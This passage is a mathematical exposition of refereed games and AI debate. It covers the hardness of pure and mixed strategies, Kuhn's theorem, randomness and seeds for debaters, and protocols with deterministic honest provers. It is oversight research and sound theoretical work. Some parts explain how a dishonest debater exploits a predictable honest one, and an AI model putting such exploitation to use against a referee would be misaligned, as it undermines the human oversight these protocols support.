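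Koller and Megiddo's *The complexity of two-person zero-sum games in extensive form* (1992) gives an algorithm that finds optimal mixed strategies in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, if the whole tree is written out and both players have perfect recall.

For pure play without chance moves, Hansen and colleagues found a method that takes only linear time. It adapts the backward calculation for open games. Because a fixed plan does no worse against an all-seeing opponent, the calculation can treat the opponent as one. The player itself must act the same way at every position in an information set $h$, so it picks the action whose worst result across those positions is best:

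$$g(h) = \max_a\, \min_{s \in h}\, g(s_a),$$

where $s_a$ is the position that follows when the player takes action $a$ at $s$. In the three-line game, every pair of lines loses at one of the three positions, so the formula gives 0.

Hansen and colleagues point out that comparing this pure guarantee with the game's value shows whether a pure strategy is already optimal. In a win-or-lose game without chance moves, two fixed plans always produce the same winner, so a pure strategy guarantees either 1 or 0. Both players therefore have to randomize if the game's value lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the value is 0 or 1, the winning player has a fixed plan that always wins, and the other gains nothing by mixing.

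Chance moves make the best pure strategy much harder to find. With perfect recall, if at least one player lacks some information, deciding whether a pure strategy can guarantee a given amount is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Hansen and colleagues credit the hardness result to Blair and colleagues.

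Li and colleagues prove this with a game based on choosing numbers that add up to a target. For example, the numbers might be 3, 5 and 6, and the target 7. One of the three numbers is drawn at random, and the first player sees it and decides whether to keep it. The second player, who has seen neither the number nor the decision, picks one of two payment rules.

| Payment rule | If the first player keeps the number $j$ | If it does not |
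|---|---|---|
| Rule A | $3j$ | 0 |
| Rule B | $14 - 3j$ | 14 |

A pure strategy for the first player is a choice of which numbers to keep. If they add up to $S$, the average payment is $S$ under rule A and $14 - S$ under rule B, so the strategy guarantees the smaller of the two. A sum of 7 would guarantee 7, but the closest possible sums are 6 and 8, and both guarantee only 6. For larger sets of numbers, deciding whether any selection adds up to the target is NP-complete.

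Mixing removes the difficulty because a player can then reach every average between the available sums, and no longer needs to know which sums are possible. For example, if the first player keeps only the 6 half the time, and the 3 and the 5 the other half, the average of $S$ is 7 and so is the guarantee. This game has payments rather than wins and losses, but Li and colleagues show how to turn the payments into winning probabilities by adding chance moves.

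The first player in this game sees everything, but the problem is still hard because the second player has to choose a payment rule without knowing the number or the decision.

Perfect recall is essential to the efficient algorithm for mixed play. Without it, Koller and Megiddo proved, finding the best guarantee is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and the best behaviour strategy may involve irrational probabilities. Hansen and colleagues found an example with only one player. The player goes left or right three times but cannot tell the three choices apart. It loses 2 points if it goes left every time, 1 point if it goes right every time, and nothing otherwise. A pure strategy always goes the same way, so it loses at least 1. If the player goes left with probability $p$ at each choice, its average loss is

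$$2p^3 + (1-p)^3,$$

which is smallest at $p = \sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 41%. The loss is then about 0.34. This player benefits from randomizing although it has no opponent at all, because randomizing partly makes up for its lack of memory.

### When the tree is exponentially large

The referee's procedure specifies the tree of a refereed game without writing it out, much as the rules of chess specify the tree of chess. The tree can be exponentially larger than this description. Li and colleagues also classify the pure-strategy problem for such compactly described games in which play lasts only polynomially many moves. The table compares their results with those for mixed play, assuming perfect recall throughout.

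| Game | Best pure guarantee, tree written out | Best mixed guarantee, tree written out | Best pure guarantee, compact description | Best mixed guarantee, compact description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | Linear time | Linear time | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Hidden moves, no chance | Linear time | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |
| Hidden moves and chance | NP-complete | Polynomial time | NEXP-complete | EXP-complete |

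When the game has hidden moves and no chance, pure strategies are easier to compute than mixed ones, as far as anyone knows. The backward calculation can explore the tree one branch at a time and reuse its memory, so it needs only polynomial memory, though its running time is exponential. The algorithm for mixed strategies has to build the exponentially large tree before working on it, which takes exponential time.

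With chance moves, the order is reversed. The obvious way to prove that a good pure strategy exists is to write it out and check it against the opponent's best reply. In an exponentially large tree, the strategy is exponentially long, which puts the problem in NEXP. If the opponent can forget, finding its best reply is also hard, and the problem is in a larger class.

Refereed games with pure strategies cannot decide more than those with mixed strategies. A pure strategy is a special case of a mixed one, so any game in which the honest prover always has a good enough pure strategy also satisfies the rules for mixed strategies. With perfect recall, such a game therefore decides a problem in EXP. This is consistent with the NEXP result, which concerns what one player can guarantee, because a refereed game must give the honest prover a good strategy on both yes-inputs and no-inputs.

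The proof of the NEXP result also depends on tiny differences in what the first player can guarantee. It uses a game about covering a $2^n$ by $2^n$ board with colored tiles so that neighboring edges match. If a valid covering exists, the first player can guarantee at least $1 - 1/2^{2n+1}$, and otherwise at most $1 - 1/2^{2n}$. These values are too close together for a referee bound by the approximate rule to use this game.

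### When an honest prover has to randomize

For referees that toss no coins, these results prove that some honest provers have to randomize. Suppose such a referee decides a problem under the approximate rule, both provers have perfect recall, and for every yes-input the honest first prover has a pure strategy that guarantees a win probability of at least 2/3. Because the referee tosses no coins, that strategy always wins. On a no-input, the first prover has no such strategy. The problem can therefore be decided by checking whether the first prover has a pure strategy that always wins, which the backward calculation can do with polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

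The same reasoning applies to the second prover on no-inputs. So unless PSPACE = EXP, each prover in any coin-free game for an EXP-complete problem must randomize on some of the inputs where it is honest.

Coin-free games for those problems exist because the provers can supply the coins. Before play begins, the referee privately asks each prover for a string of bits. It compares the two strings position by position, as in matching pennies, and records heads where the bits match and tails where they differ. If the honest prover picks its bits at random, every toss is fair and the dishonest prover cannot predict it. The referee can then run any game that needs coins. If the honest prover always sent the same bits, its opponent could choose every toss.

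A referee with its own coins does not need this help. For such referees, the theorems establish which problems a game can decide if the provers are allowed to mix, but they do not prove that every protocol requires honest provers to do so. Researchers have built protocols in which the honest prover answers deterministically.

Gutoski cites the theorem that a referee can decide every problem in NEXP by questioning two cooperating provers who cannot communicate with each other. The first prover in a refereed game can play both of these parts if it forgets each question before it hears the next. On a yes-input, it can follow a fixed plan, because a mixed strategy's chance of success is an average over fixed plans, and at least one of them does as well as the average. On a no-input, the referee's random questions expose the false claim with high probability, so the second prover need not do anything.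 The game therefore decides every problem in NEXP, which includes all of EXP, without either honest prover randomizing.

Something similar is true of games in which each prover sends a single message and the referee asks nothing. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* shows that estimating the value of these games is complete for the "promise" version of a class called $S_2^p$. This class consists of the problems for which the honest prover always has one message that beats every message the other could send. Under the approximate rule, then, if a game of this kind can decide a problem with mixed strategies, another game of the same kind can decide it with an honest prover that never randomizes, even though the honest prover may have to randomize in the original game.

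## How much randomness and memory a prover needs

Kuhn's theorem (1953) shows that a prover with perfect recall does just as well choosing each move at random when it comes up as choosing a whole plan at random at the start, though a prover that forgets can do much worse. A random number only a few bits longer than everything its opponent can read is enough for a prover to come within 0.1 of the game's value.

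### Drawing a plan or drawing each move

Suppose that before two rounds of matching pennies, the first player tosses a fair coin and shows the result in both rounds. The player can get the same play by randomizing move by move, tossing the coin in round one and repeating the result in round two. In round two it shows one side with probability 1, but it has to remember the first toss to know which side.

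Kuhn's theorem says that this kind of translation is always possible with perfect recall. Von Stengel derives it from the sequence form, a compact description of a game that several researchers found independently, beginning with Romanovskii in 1962. The sequence form assigns probabilities to a player's sequences of moves instead of to complete plans. In two-round matching pennies, let $x_H$ be the probability that the first player shows heads in round one. Let $x_{Ht,H}$ be the probability that it shows heads in round one and, if the opponent's coin turns out to be tails, heads again in round two. The constraints are

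$$
\begin{aligned}
x_\varnothing &= 1, & x_H + x_T &= x_\varnothing,\\
x_{Hh,H} + x_{Hh,T} &= x_H, & x_{Ht,H} + x_{Ht,T} &= x_H,\\
x_{Th,H} + x_{Th,T} &= x_T, & x_{Tt,H} + x_{Tt,T} &= x_T,
\end{aligned}
$$

and no $x$ may be negative. The empty sequence $\varnothing$ stands for the start of the game. Each of the other equations says that the probability of arriving in a situation is shared out among the moves available there. The opponent's choices don't appear in these probabilities, which is why both equations in the second row add up to the whole of $x_H$.

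Any mixed strategy produces numbers that satisfy these equations. For example, $x_{Ht,H}$ is the total probability of all the plans that contain those moves. In the corresponding behaviour strategy, the player in situation $Ht$ shows heads with probability $x_{Ht,H}/x_H$. If $x_H$ is 0, the situation never arises and any probability will do. The probability of each course of play is the product of the two players' sequence probabilities and the probabilities of any chance moves. The behaviour strategy has the same sequence probabilities as the mixed strategy, so it produces each outcome with the same probability against every opponent, which proves the theorem.

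The division works only with perfect recall, because a player who forgot how its first coin landed could not tell whether to divide by $x_H$ or $x_T$.

The sequence form also makes optimal strategies easier to compute. Two-round matching pennies has 32 plans and 11 sequences, but the three-round game has about 2.1 million plans and only 43 sequences. For a fixed opposing strategy, the winning probability is linear in the $x$'s, so linear programming can find an optimal strategy without listing the plans. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed the resulting algorithm, which Hansen and colleagues call more practical than the earlier one by Koller and Megiddo.

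For an AI debater, perfect recall means that every call to the model includes all the debater's own earlier moves and everything it has been shown. The theorem still applies if the debater discards the private reasoning behind its earlier moves, because sequences record only moves and observations. Cutting off the start of a long transcript can break perfect recall.

### Calls that cannot see one another

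Developers sometimes split a long task among separate calls to the same model. Suppose an author has written two lines, A and B, and one of them is false. Checking a line takes two steps. A separate call to the honest prover supplies each step, and neither call sees the other's output. The referee catches the false line only if both calls work on it.

If the calls choose line A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the honest prover wins with probability $pq$ when the falsehood is in A and $(1-p)(1-q)$ when it is in B. The product of these probabilities is $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4.

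| How the two calls choose | Winning probability the honest prover can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Each follows a fixed plan | 0 |
| Each draws independently | 1/4 |
| Both follow one coin toss hidden from the author | 1/2 |

The game is a version of an example in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2018), where two teammates can agree on tactics beforehand but cannot talk during play. Such a team is mathematically equivalent to one forgetful player. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that a mixed strategy coordinates choices across situations and therefore assumes memory.

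The minimax theorem fails here too. With independent draws, the honest prover can guarantee only 1/4, but the author cannot hold it below 1/2, because both calls might pick the right line. The game has no value, and whichever side commits to its probabilities last has an advantage.

The loss grows quickly with the number of calls. If a check takes ten steps in ten separate calls, independent draws guarantee a win probability of only $2^{-10}$, or about 0.1%, while a shared coin toss still guarantees 50%. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, prove a general limit on this loss. Suppose each of $k$ teammates makes one choice among $s$ options, and a shared source of randomness would let them guarantee a winning probability of $v$. With independent draws, they can still guarantee at least

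$$\frac{v}{s^{\,k-1}}.$$

The ten-step check loses exactly this much, so no better general limit is possible for teammates with two options each.

One remedy is to show each call what the earlier calls produced. Another is to give all the calls the same random number, hidden from the opponent, and have each call derive its choice from it. This coordinates the calls but doesn't pass on information that one of them receives during play. If only the first call receives the line the opponent has disputed, the second can use the number to work out what the first would do for each possible line, but not which line was disputed. Farina and colleagues give an example in which a team with a shared coin is still forgetful for this reason.

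A shared random number can even do harm if nothing distinguishes one call from another. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) describes a player who decides twice without knowing which decision it is making, and who wins only by choosing one particular action first and the other second. Any plan picks the same action both times, so drawing a plan at random in advance never wins. If the player instead randomizes separately at each decision, choosing the first action with probability $p$, it wins with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. Two calls that receive identical prompts and the same random number are like the player who draws a plan in advance. Numbering the calls lets a fixed plan win every time.

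Memory cannot lower what a prover can guarantee in a refereed game, since the prover is free to ignore it. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) shows that memory can leave a player worse off in games that are not zero-sum. Its example is an investment bot that a customer can trust only as long as the bot cannot tell whether its free trial has ended. The paper also proves that deciding where to add a limited amount of memory is NP-hard, even in games with one player, so there is probably no fast general method for deciding which calls should see which others.

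### How few plans are enough

An optimal mixed strategy can randomize over an enormous number of plans, but a prover can often do just as well with very few. Suppose an argument has 1,000 lines, one of them false, and the honest prover names 500 for the referee to check. The prover can choose those lines in more than $10^{299}$ ways. The value of the game is 1/2, and the prover can secure it with a single coin toss, naming the first 500 lines on heads and the last 500 on tails.

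Something close to this holds in every zero-sum game. If the opponent has $N$ plans, a player can come within $\varepsilon$ of the value by choosing uniformly from a list of about $\ln N/(2\varepsilon^2)$ plans. Ingo Althöfer proved this in 1994, and Lipton and Young proved it independently the same year in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*.

The proof builds the list by sampling. Draw $k$ plans $a_1,\dots,a_k$ independently from an optimal mix, and fix one opposing plan $b$. The numbers $w(a_i,b)$ are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have an expected value of at least $v$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, gives

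$$\Pr\left[\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k w(a_i,b) \le v-\varepsilon\right] \le e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}.$$

The chance that the list does this badly against at least one of the $N$ opposing plans is at most the sum of the $N$ separate chances, a step known as the union bound. The sum is at most $N e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$, which is less than 1 once

$$k > \frac{\ln N}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Some list of $k$ plans must then do well against every opposing plan.

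In a debate, $N$ can be doubly exponential. An opponent that chooses between two moves after reading one of $2^m$ possible transcripts has $N = 2^{2^m}$ plans. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the list needs about $50 \ln N \approx 35 \times 2^m$ plans. A list of $64 \times 2^m$ plans is enough, and choosing from it takes $m + 6$ random bits. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 adds six or seven bits.

An error of 0.1 is tolerable in a refereed game. If the honest prover's optimal mix wins with probability 2/3, a strategy drawn at random from the list still wins with probability at least 0.56. The referee can raise that probability by repeating the game, as long as the prover draws again from the list each time.

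Exact play can take far more randomness than approximate play. According to Kalyanaraman and Umans (2007), in *Algorithms for Playing Games with Limited Randomness*, a player facing $N$ opposing plans never needs more than $N$ plans of its own to play an equilibrium exactly. Some games require all $N$. For example, if the honest prover may name only one of $n$ lines, it must use all $n$ choices, because the author could safely put the falsehood in any line the prover never names. For $m = 20$, a uniform choice among $N$ plans takes about a million random bits, compared with 26 for play within 0.1 of the value. Kalyanaraman and Umans also note that the list of plans for approximate play cannot in general be shorter than about $\log N$, so the seed, the random number that selects a plan, cannot be much shorter than $m$ bits.

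The short seed selects a very long plan. If the prover could face $2^{20}$ situations with two moves in each, writing out one plan takes about a million bits, and the list for $m = 20$ contains 67 million plans. With $m$ in the thousands, no computer could store even one plan. A prover with unlimited computing power can compute the move it needs from the seed and the current situation. A real debater needs a compact rule for computing that move, and the sampling proof does not provide one.

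Some methods find the list when the game is small enough to write out. *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) gives one such method. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* uses another, by Freund and Schapire. In each round, one player lowers the probability of plans that have done badly, and the other picks a best reply. The collected best replies form a near-optimal list, about 18 times as long as the sampling bound requires. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2024) argues that small, carefully chosen sets of plans can almost match full mixes in many practical uses, and that full mixes are harder to interpret and implement.

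### Where the randomness can come from

Token sampling is the most direct source of randomness. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and the software draws one. If the model's input includes the full transcript, sampling can be as good as any mixed strategy. But the model's probabilities have to be right, and in experiments they often were not.

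A debater can avoid part of that difficulty by drawing a number from an outside random number generator and following a rule such as "on 1, leave out line 1". The debater still has to work out the right rule, but its own output probabilities no longer matter.

The developer can also put a secret seed in the debater's input and always take the most likely output. The network is then deterministic given its full input, so its policy has zero entropy, but an opponent who cannot see the seed still faces a mixed strategy. A prover's protection therefore depends on the entropy of its moves given what the opponent knows.

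A prover's random seed must be long enough to closely approximate the probabilities in its mixed strategy. In the three-line game, two random bits give four equally likely seeds, which cannot be divided evenly among the three pairs of lines. One pair gets two seeds, and this uneven mix has an exploitability of 1/6. With eight bits, the 256 seeds divide into groups of 85, 85 and 86, and the exploitability is less than 0.003.

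A prover that keeps reusing a seed also becomes predictable. Suppose a prover plays matching pennies repeatedly, computing every coin from one seed of $r$ bits, and the opponent knows the program but not the seed. Before each round, the opponent can list the seeds that fit the coins shown so far and predict the coin that most of them would produce. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining seeds, so the opponent is wrong at most $r$ times. With a 26-bit seed, the prover wins at most 26 rounds, however long they play. The small-support theorem covers such inference within a single debate, because the $N$ opposing plans include those that react to the prover's earlier moves, but it does not cover an opponent that uses what it learned in one debate in the next.

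Real opponents cannot list every seed if a seed is a few hundred bits long, and cryptographic random number generators rely on this. Kalyanaraman and Umans show that a player with $n$ plans can play $T$ rounds using a random string whose length grows only with $\log n$ and $\log\log T$, instead of the roughly $T \log n$ bits that fresh draws can take. The shorter string is safe only if the opponent does not infer it from past moves.

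### Private information and visible questions

Private information can replace deliberate randomizing altogether. *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (Harsanyi, 1973) considers games in which each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways the others cannot see. Suppose a player in matching pennies privately receives a tiny bonus for showing heads, equally likely to be positive or negative. Against an opponent who shows heads half the time, heads and tails win equally often, so the player's strictly best choice is heads if the bonus is positive and tails if it is negative. The player never randomizes, but its opponent, who cannot see the bonus, faces a 50–50 mix. Harsanyi's purification theorem shows that, under certain conditions, pure equilibria of such games approach the mixed equilibria of the original game as the variations shrink.

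A debater rewarded only for winning has no private bonuses, but other private information can also let it replace a mixed strategy with a pure one. *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* proves that a finite game has a pure-strategy equilibrium if each player observes a random variable that takes no single value with positive probability and is independent of the other players' observations and payoffs. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* shows that, under fairly weak conditions on the players' information, a pure strategy can replace any mixed one with little effect on anyone's expected payoff, whatever the others play. Giving a debater a secret seed provides this kind of private information, but the seed has only finitely many values, so the pure strategy matches the mixed one only approximately, as the eight-bit example shows.

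The question under debate cannot serve as the seed, because the opponent sees it too. For example, an honest, deterministic prover might play the three-line game on 300 questions, choose which line to leave out based on each question's wording, and happen to leave out each line 100 times. Its overall record would look like that of a prover that randomizes correctly. But an opponent with a copy of the prover could run it on each question, put the falsehood in the line it will leave out, and win all 300 debates.

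In symbols, let $x_z$ be the strategy the debater uses on question $z$. Then

$$\sum_z \Pr(z)\,\min_b W(x_z,b) \;\le\; \min_b \sum_z \Pr(z)\,W(x_z,b).$$

On the left, the opponent chooses its reply after seeing the question, and on the right it must use the same reply for every question. For the debater with 300 questions, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2/3. Refereed games require the honest prover to do well on every input, so only the left side matters. Variation across questions protects a debater only against opponents who cannot predict how its choices depend on the question. The developer can make the choices harder to predict by computing each one from the question and a secret key, but the key is then a reused seed, and it is safe only if the opponent lacks the computing power to break it.

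## Constructed protocols in which the honest prover answers deterministically

If the referee has private coins, the honest prover can sometimes play deterministically. Kol and Raz give an example that combines the one-round games from Feige and Kilian's *Making Games Short* (1997) with a method that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum devised in 2008 for checking a computation with a single prover. Every question in this protocol has exactly one correct answer. The honest prover always gives that answer and wins with high probability, even if its opponent knows its strategy.

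### Turning a circuit into polynomials

The first prover argues that the output of a Boolean circuit is 1, and the second argues that it is 0. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each compute a simple function of two bits, such as AND or OR. This circuit is arranged in layers, with the output gate in layer 0 and the input bits in the bottom layer, and every gate takes its two bits from the layer just below. The circuit may be far too large for the referee to evaluate.

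If the provers simply listed the value of every gate, a dishonest one could hide a single false bit among millions. Kol and Raz's protocol avoids this by encoding each layer as a polynomial. Suppose a layer has eight gates, whose labels are the three-digit binary numbers from 000 to 111. Exactly one polynomial in three variables has degree at most 1 in each variable and equals each gate's value at that gate's label. If only gate 111 outputs 1, for example, the polynomial is

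$$\tilde V(a,b,c) = abc.$$

This polynomial also has values at points that are not labels. All calculations use remainders after division by a fixed prime, here 101, so each variable can take 101 values. This number system is a finite field. At the point (9, 10, 12), the product is 1,080, which leaves a remainder of 70.

If a prover lies about the value of one gate, the polynomial that encodes the values changes at about 97% of all points, so a check at a single random point will usually reveal the lie.

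The polynomials of neighboring layers are also related. If a gate's two input bits are $u$ and $v$, an AND gate outputs $uv$ and an OR gate outputs $u+v-uv$. Each layer's polynomial is therefore a sum over pairs of labels in the layer below,

$$\tilde V_i(z)=\sum_{w_0,\,w_1}\beta_i(z,w_0,w_1)\,\tilde V_{i+1}(w_0)\,\tilde V_{i+1}(w_1),$$

where $\beta_i$ depends only on the circuit's wiring. With eight gates in a layer, the sum has 64 terms, but with a million gates it has a trillion. The referee therefore deals with one digit of the labels at a time. Let $\Phi_{i,\ell}(z,x_1,\dots,x_\ell)$ be what remains of the sum after fixing the first $\ell$ digits of the pair $(w_0,w_1)$ at $x_1,\dots,x_\ell$. With no digits fixed, this is the whole sum, $\tilde V_i(z)$. With all of them fixed, it is a single term, which the referee can compute from two values in the layer below.

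### The questions and the answers

The referee sends curves to the first prover, and points and lines to the second. A curve maps a number $r$ to a point whose coordinates are low-degree polynomials in $r$, and a line is a curve of degree 1. For each layer below the output, the referee builds a curve $Z_i$ of degree 2 and picks a secret number $\zeta_i$. It sends the whole curve to the first prover and only the point $z_i = Z_i(\zeta_i)$ to the second. For each number $\ell$ of fixed digits, the referee also builds a curve $C_{i,\ell}$ for the first prover and a line $D_{i,\ell}$ for the second.

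| | First prover | Second prover |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | Curves $Z_i$ and $C_{i,\ell}$ | Points $z_i$ and lines $D_{i,\ell}$ |
| Returns if honest | $U_i(r)=\tilde V_i(Z_i(r))$ and $T_{i,\ell}(r,t)=\Phi_{i,\ell}(Z_i(r),C_{i,\ell}(t))$ | $Q_{i,\ell}(t)=\Phi_{i,\ell}(z_i,D_{i,\ell}(t))$ |
| Does not learn | $\zeta_i$ and $\gamma_{i,\ell}$ | $\delta_{i,\ell}$ |

The secret numbers $\gamma$ and $\delta$ link the two provers' questions. Each line starts at a secret position $\gamma$ on the first prover's curve. The next curve takes the point at a secret position $\delta$ on that line and extends it by one more digit:

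$$D_{i,\ell}(0)=C_{i,\ell}(\gamma_{i,\ell}), \qquad C_{i,\ell+1}(\alpha)=\big(D_{i,\ell}(\delta_{i,\ell}),\,\alpha\big)\ \text{ for every digit } \alpha.$$

Once all the digits are fixed, the secret point on the last line consists of two points, $w_0$ and $w_1$. The next layer's curve $Z_{i+1}$ passes through them at $r=0$ and $r=1$.

The referee otherwise chooses the curves and lines at random. Kol and Raz prove that a prover's questions contain no information about the positions at which the referee will check that prover's answers. The main reason is that when a line leaves its starting point in a random direction, its point at position $\delta$ is equally likely to be any point. The first prover therefore learns nothing about where the line started from anything the referee builds from that point.

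The formulas in the table determine every answer an honest prover gives. The paper's general definition allows honest provers to toss coins, but they don't need to in this protocol.

### One comparison in numbers

Suppose that in the eight-gate layer, where $\tilde V(a,b,c)=abc$, the referee draws the curve $Z(r) = (r^2,\ r^2+1,\ r^2+r)$. An honest first prover returns

$$U^*(r) = r^2(r^2+1)(r^2+r) = r^3+r^4+r^5+r^6.$$

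If the secret number $\zeta$ is 3, the second prover receives the point (9, 10, 12) and reports that the polynomial's value there is 70. The referee computes $U^*(3) = 1{,}080$, which leaves a remainder of 70, so the answers match.

A dishonest first prover wants to misstate the polynomial at $r=0$ or $r=1$, because the referee will use those two values to work out the layer above. Suppose it returns a polynomial $U$ of degree at most 6 that differs from $U^*$. The difference $U-U^*$ has degree at most 6, so it is zero at no more than six values of $r$. If the referee draws $\zeta$ from all 101 numbers, the false polynomial passes the comparison with probability at most 6/101, or about 5.9%. The actual protocol excludes 0 and 1, leaving 99 choices for $\zeta$, which raises the bound slightly to 6/99.

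The dishonest prover can decide where its polynomial agrees with the true one. For any six numbers $a_1,\dots,a_6$, it could return

$$U(r) = U^*(r) + (r-a_1)(r-a_2)\cdots(r-a_6).$$

If it knew that $\zeta$ was 3, it would include 3 among the six and pass every time. Without that knowledge, any six numbers other than 0 and 1 work equally well, so choosing them at random doesn't help.

The honest prover's rule can be public as long as its actual answers stay hidden. If the dishonest first prover learned that the second had answered 70, it could return $2U^*(r)-70$. This polynomial equals 70 wherever $U^*$ does, so it is certain to pass, even though it equals $-70$ instead of 0 at $r=0$. In the one-round protocol, both provers answer at the same time over private channels, so neither can see the other's answer.

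### From one comparison to a verdict

The referee starts with the input layer, whose polynomial it can evaluate by itself at a single point, and works up to the output. Let the input layer be layer $d$, and let $2m$ be the number of digits in a pair of labels.

1. The referee evaluates the input layer's polynomial at $z_d$ and compares the result with $U_d(\zeta_d)$.
2. It uses $U_d(0)$ and $U_d(1)$ to compute one term of the sum for layer $d-1$ and compares this with $Q_{d-1,2m}(\delta_{d-1,2m})$.
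3. It compares $T_{d-1,2m}(\zeta_{d-1},\gamma_{d-1,2m})$ with $Q_{d-1,2m}(0)$.
4. It adds up $T_{d-1,2m}(\zeta_{d-1},\alpha)$ over all digits $\alpha$ and compares the total with $Q_{d-1,2m-1}(\delta_{d-1,2m-1})$.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with one digit fewer each time. At the end of these repetitions it has the value of layer $d-1$ at $z_{d-1}$, and it moves up a layer.

At the first mismatch, the referee rules against the prover whose polynomial it is checking. If there is no mismatch, it accepts the value it has computed for the output gate. A layer of eight gates takes 14 comparisons.

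The small chances of error do not add up over the many comparisons. All the honest prover's polynomials are correct, so every comparison succeeds until the referee reaches the dishonest prover's first false polynomial. If that comparison fails, the referee correctly rules against the dishonest prover and the game ends. A wrong verdict is possible only if that polynomial passes its check. Which polynomial is the first false one depends only on the dishonest prover's questions and its own coin tosses, so the secret position is still completely random to that prover.

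The protocol uses a field large enough to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below $1/\log_2 s$, where $s$ is the number of wires in the circuit. For a circuit with 65,536 wires, this bound is 1/16, and the field has at least 196,608 elements. An honest prover who never randomizes therefore wins with probability at least 15/16.

### More rounds and larger circuits

In the one-round protocol, message length grows in proportion to the number of layers. Kol and Raz shorten the messages by using extra rounds to find a small group of layers that contains an error. For a selection of layers, the referee sends $Z_i$ to the first prover and $z_i$ to the second, and compares the polynomial it gets from one with the number it gets from the other, as in the eight-gate example. The provers disagree about the output but agree about the input, so there must be two selected layers where they agree on the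 lower and disagree on the upper. The referee then searches between those two layers in the same way.

With a million layers and three rounds, two rounds of searching leave at most 200 layers, and the referee runs the one-round protocol on those in the third round. The honest answers are again unique. The first prover returns the true polynomial on each curve, and the second returns the true value at each point.

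For very large circuits, the referee may not have time to compute the wiring function $\beta_i$, so it asks both provers for values of $\beta_i$ along their curves and lines. If the provers disagree, the referee settles the dispute with another one-round game of the same kind, in which the honest answers are also unique. For circuits with a sufficiently regular structure, the referee's running time with $r$ rounds is at most $d^{1/r}$ times a power of $\log s$.

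Kol and Raz's theorem implies, though they do not state it, that every problem in EXP has a refereed game in which the provers have perfect recall and the honest one never randomizes. An exponential-time computation corresponds to an exponentially large circuit with a regular structure. If $s$ and $d$ are both about $2^n$ and the referee uses $n/\log_2 n$ rounds, then $d^{1/r} = n$, so the referee finishes in time polynomial in $n$. The provers need exponential time, which refereed games allow. This is consistent with the proof that some honest provers must randomize, because that proof covers only referees that don't flip coins.

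It is less clear whether the honest provers in Feige and Kilian's own game for EXP problems answer deterministically. Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, report that the game relies on arithmetization, which turns a computation into polynomials, but they do not describe how the honest provers choose their answers. In protocols of this type, the honest prover usually has one correct polynomial to send, so deterministic answers are likely.

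### Checking hired computers and comparing models

Similar protocols let a client with a weak computer hire two or more servers to run a large computation, and then referee any disagreement between them itself. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, call this refereed delegation. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. Their one-round protocol, found independently of Kol and Raz's similar one, is secure however much computing power a cheating server has. The one-round protocols then known for a single server were secure only against cheaters with limited computing power.

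*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) also describes a more practical protocol, with a prototype called Quin that works on ordinary Windows programs. In tests on live cloud servers, it was efficient for both the client and the servers.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) uses competing provers to pick the more accurate of two machine-learning models. In the simplest version, the referee draws random test cases and sends them to both provers, who report what each model predicts and what the correct answer is. If the reports differ anywhere, the referee looks up one disputed value itself and from then on relies on the prover who had it right. Comparing the models' error rates to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 test cases, but the referee has to look up only one value. This matters when every correct answer requires an expensive laboratory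 experiment, as it can when the models predict how proteins interact.

The honest prover in this protocol also makes no choices, since it only reports facts. Both provers can see all the questions, unlike in the circuit protocol. The referee can settle any disagreement with certainty, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by knowing which test cases the referee has drawn.

### A good guarantee can fall short of the optimum

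The 2/3 rule requires only that the honest prover have a strategy that wins often enough, which need not be minimax-optimal. Suppose an author writes two lines, one of which is false. The honest prover can ask the referee to check both lines moderately, or to check one thoroughly and the other quickly. The table gives the honest prover's probability of winning.

| Honest prover asks for | Line A is false | Line B is false |
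|---|---|---|
| A moderate check of both lines | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A thorough check of A and a quick look at B | 1 | 0.5 |
| A thorough check of B and a quick look at A | 0.5 | 1 |

A prover that always asks for the moderate check wins 70% of the time, which satisfies the rule and is all the referee needs. But a prover that tosses a coin between the other two options wins 75% of the time, which is the value of the game, so the fixed plan has an exploitability of 0.05.

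A plan that guarantees a winning probability of $g$ has an exploitability of at most $1-g$, because no game has a value above 1. Truthful answers therefore have an exploitability of at most 1/16 for the circuit with 65,536 wires. Kol and Raz do not prove that truthful answers are exactly optimal, and their protocol doesn't depend on it.

The distinction matters if the provers care about winning rather than following the protocol. In the table, a prover that wants to win as often as possible would abandon the moderate check. The referee's verdict would be at least as reliable as before, because a minimax-optimal strategy guarantees at least as much as any fixed plan. But a prover that departs from the plan without finding a better strategy can lose the plan's guarantee.

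Like Kol and Raz, *Refereed Learning* assumes that one prover follows the protocol, but it suggests that such protocols often keep their guarantees when both provers act strategically. As evidence, it cites the practical use of refereed delegation in settings where provers have an incentive to tell the truth.

### When the referee can do the mixing

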